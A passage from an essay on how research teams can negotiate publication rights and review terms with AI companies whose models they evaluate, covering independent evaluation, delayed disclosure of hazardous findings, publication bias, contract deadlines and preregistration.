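The alternative is to evaluate a model without the company's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each of METR's evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The evaluations of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, are marked as having no company involvement. METR takes no payment for either kind, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR can publish what it likes about an independent evaluation, but it can only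 test what is publicly available.

Delaying publication can also protect people. If the team finds a prompt that reliably makes a deployed model explain how to build a weapon, it should tell the company before making the prompt public. Security researchers routinely give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The wait ends when the flaw is fixed or the time is up.

The cost of review falls on readers, who see only the papers that get through. Suppose a share *f* of a company's safety results are favourable, and its reviewers approve a share *a* of the favourable ones and *b* of the others. The favourable share of published results is then

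*af* / (*af* + *b*(1 − *f*)).

Suppose half the results are favourable, and reviewers approve 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. Then 64% of the published results will be favourable, and the literature could mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. These rates are hypothetical because companies don't seem to publish how many papers they refuse. Even the true rates would leave out the projects that the former OpenAI employee described, which researchers abandon before they have anything to submit.

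A university partner can reduce this bias because it has its own right to publish, but it can't remove the bias if it depends on the company for access. A professor who wants access to next year's model faces the same pressure that METR and Redwood did. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

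### Terms to negotiate

The most useful contract term is a review deadline after which silence counts as consent. Without it, a lawyer who is too busy to review a paper can block its publication. Thirty days would suit the June team much better than sixty, and correcting a typo shouldn't restart the review period.

The contract should also list the grounds on which the company can ask for changes. Trade secrets, personal data, unfiled patents and specific hazardous details are reasonable grounds. A phrase such as "information that could harm the company's interests" is too broad, because it would let the company ask for changes to avoid embarrassment. If a paper contains a hazardous detail, the company could ask to delay publication until a set date while it fixes the problem.

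Some disputes will remain, because a fact about training can be both a trade secret and the reason a model is dangerous. Anthropic lets METR publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. A university team could ask for the same right, or name someone outside both organizations to read the disputed passage in confidence. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

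The paper should disclose the company's review. A sentence or two could state who at the company read the manuscript, for how long, what kinds of information the company's reviewers removed, and whether they could have blocked the conclusions. Naming the company might identify the authors during double-blind review, so the submission can refer to "a model developer" and the camera-ready version can give the name.

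Disclosure doesn't help when a paper is never published. Medicine partly addresses this problem by having researchers register clinical trials before they enrol patients, so others can notice if the results don't appear. A joint team could post a short public plan in its first week, before anyone knows whether the company will like the results. The company would probably want to review the plan too, but it would have to object to the research question because there would be no results yet.
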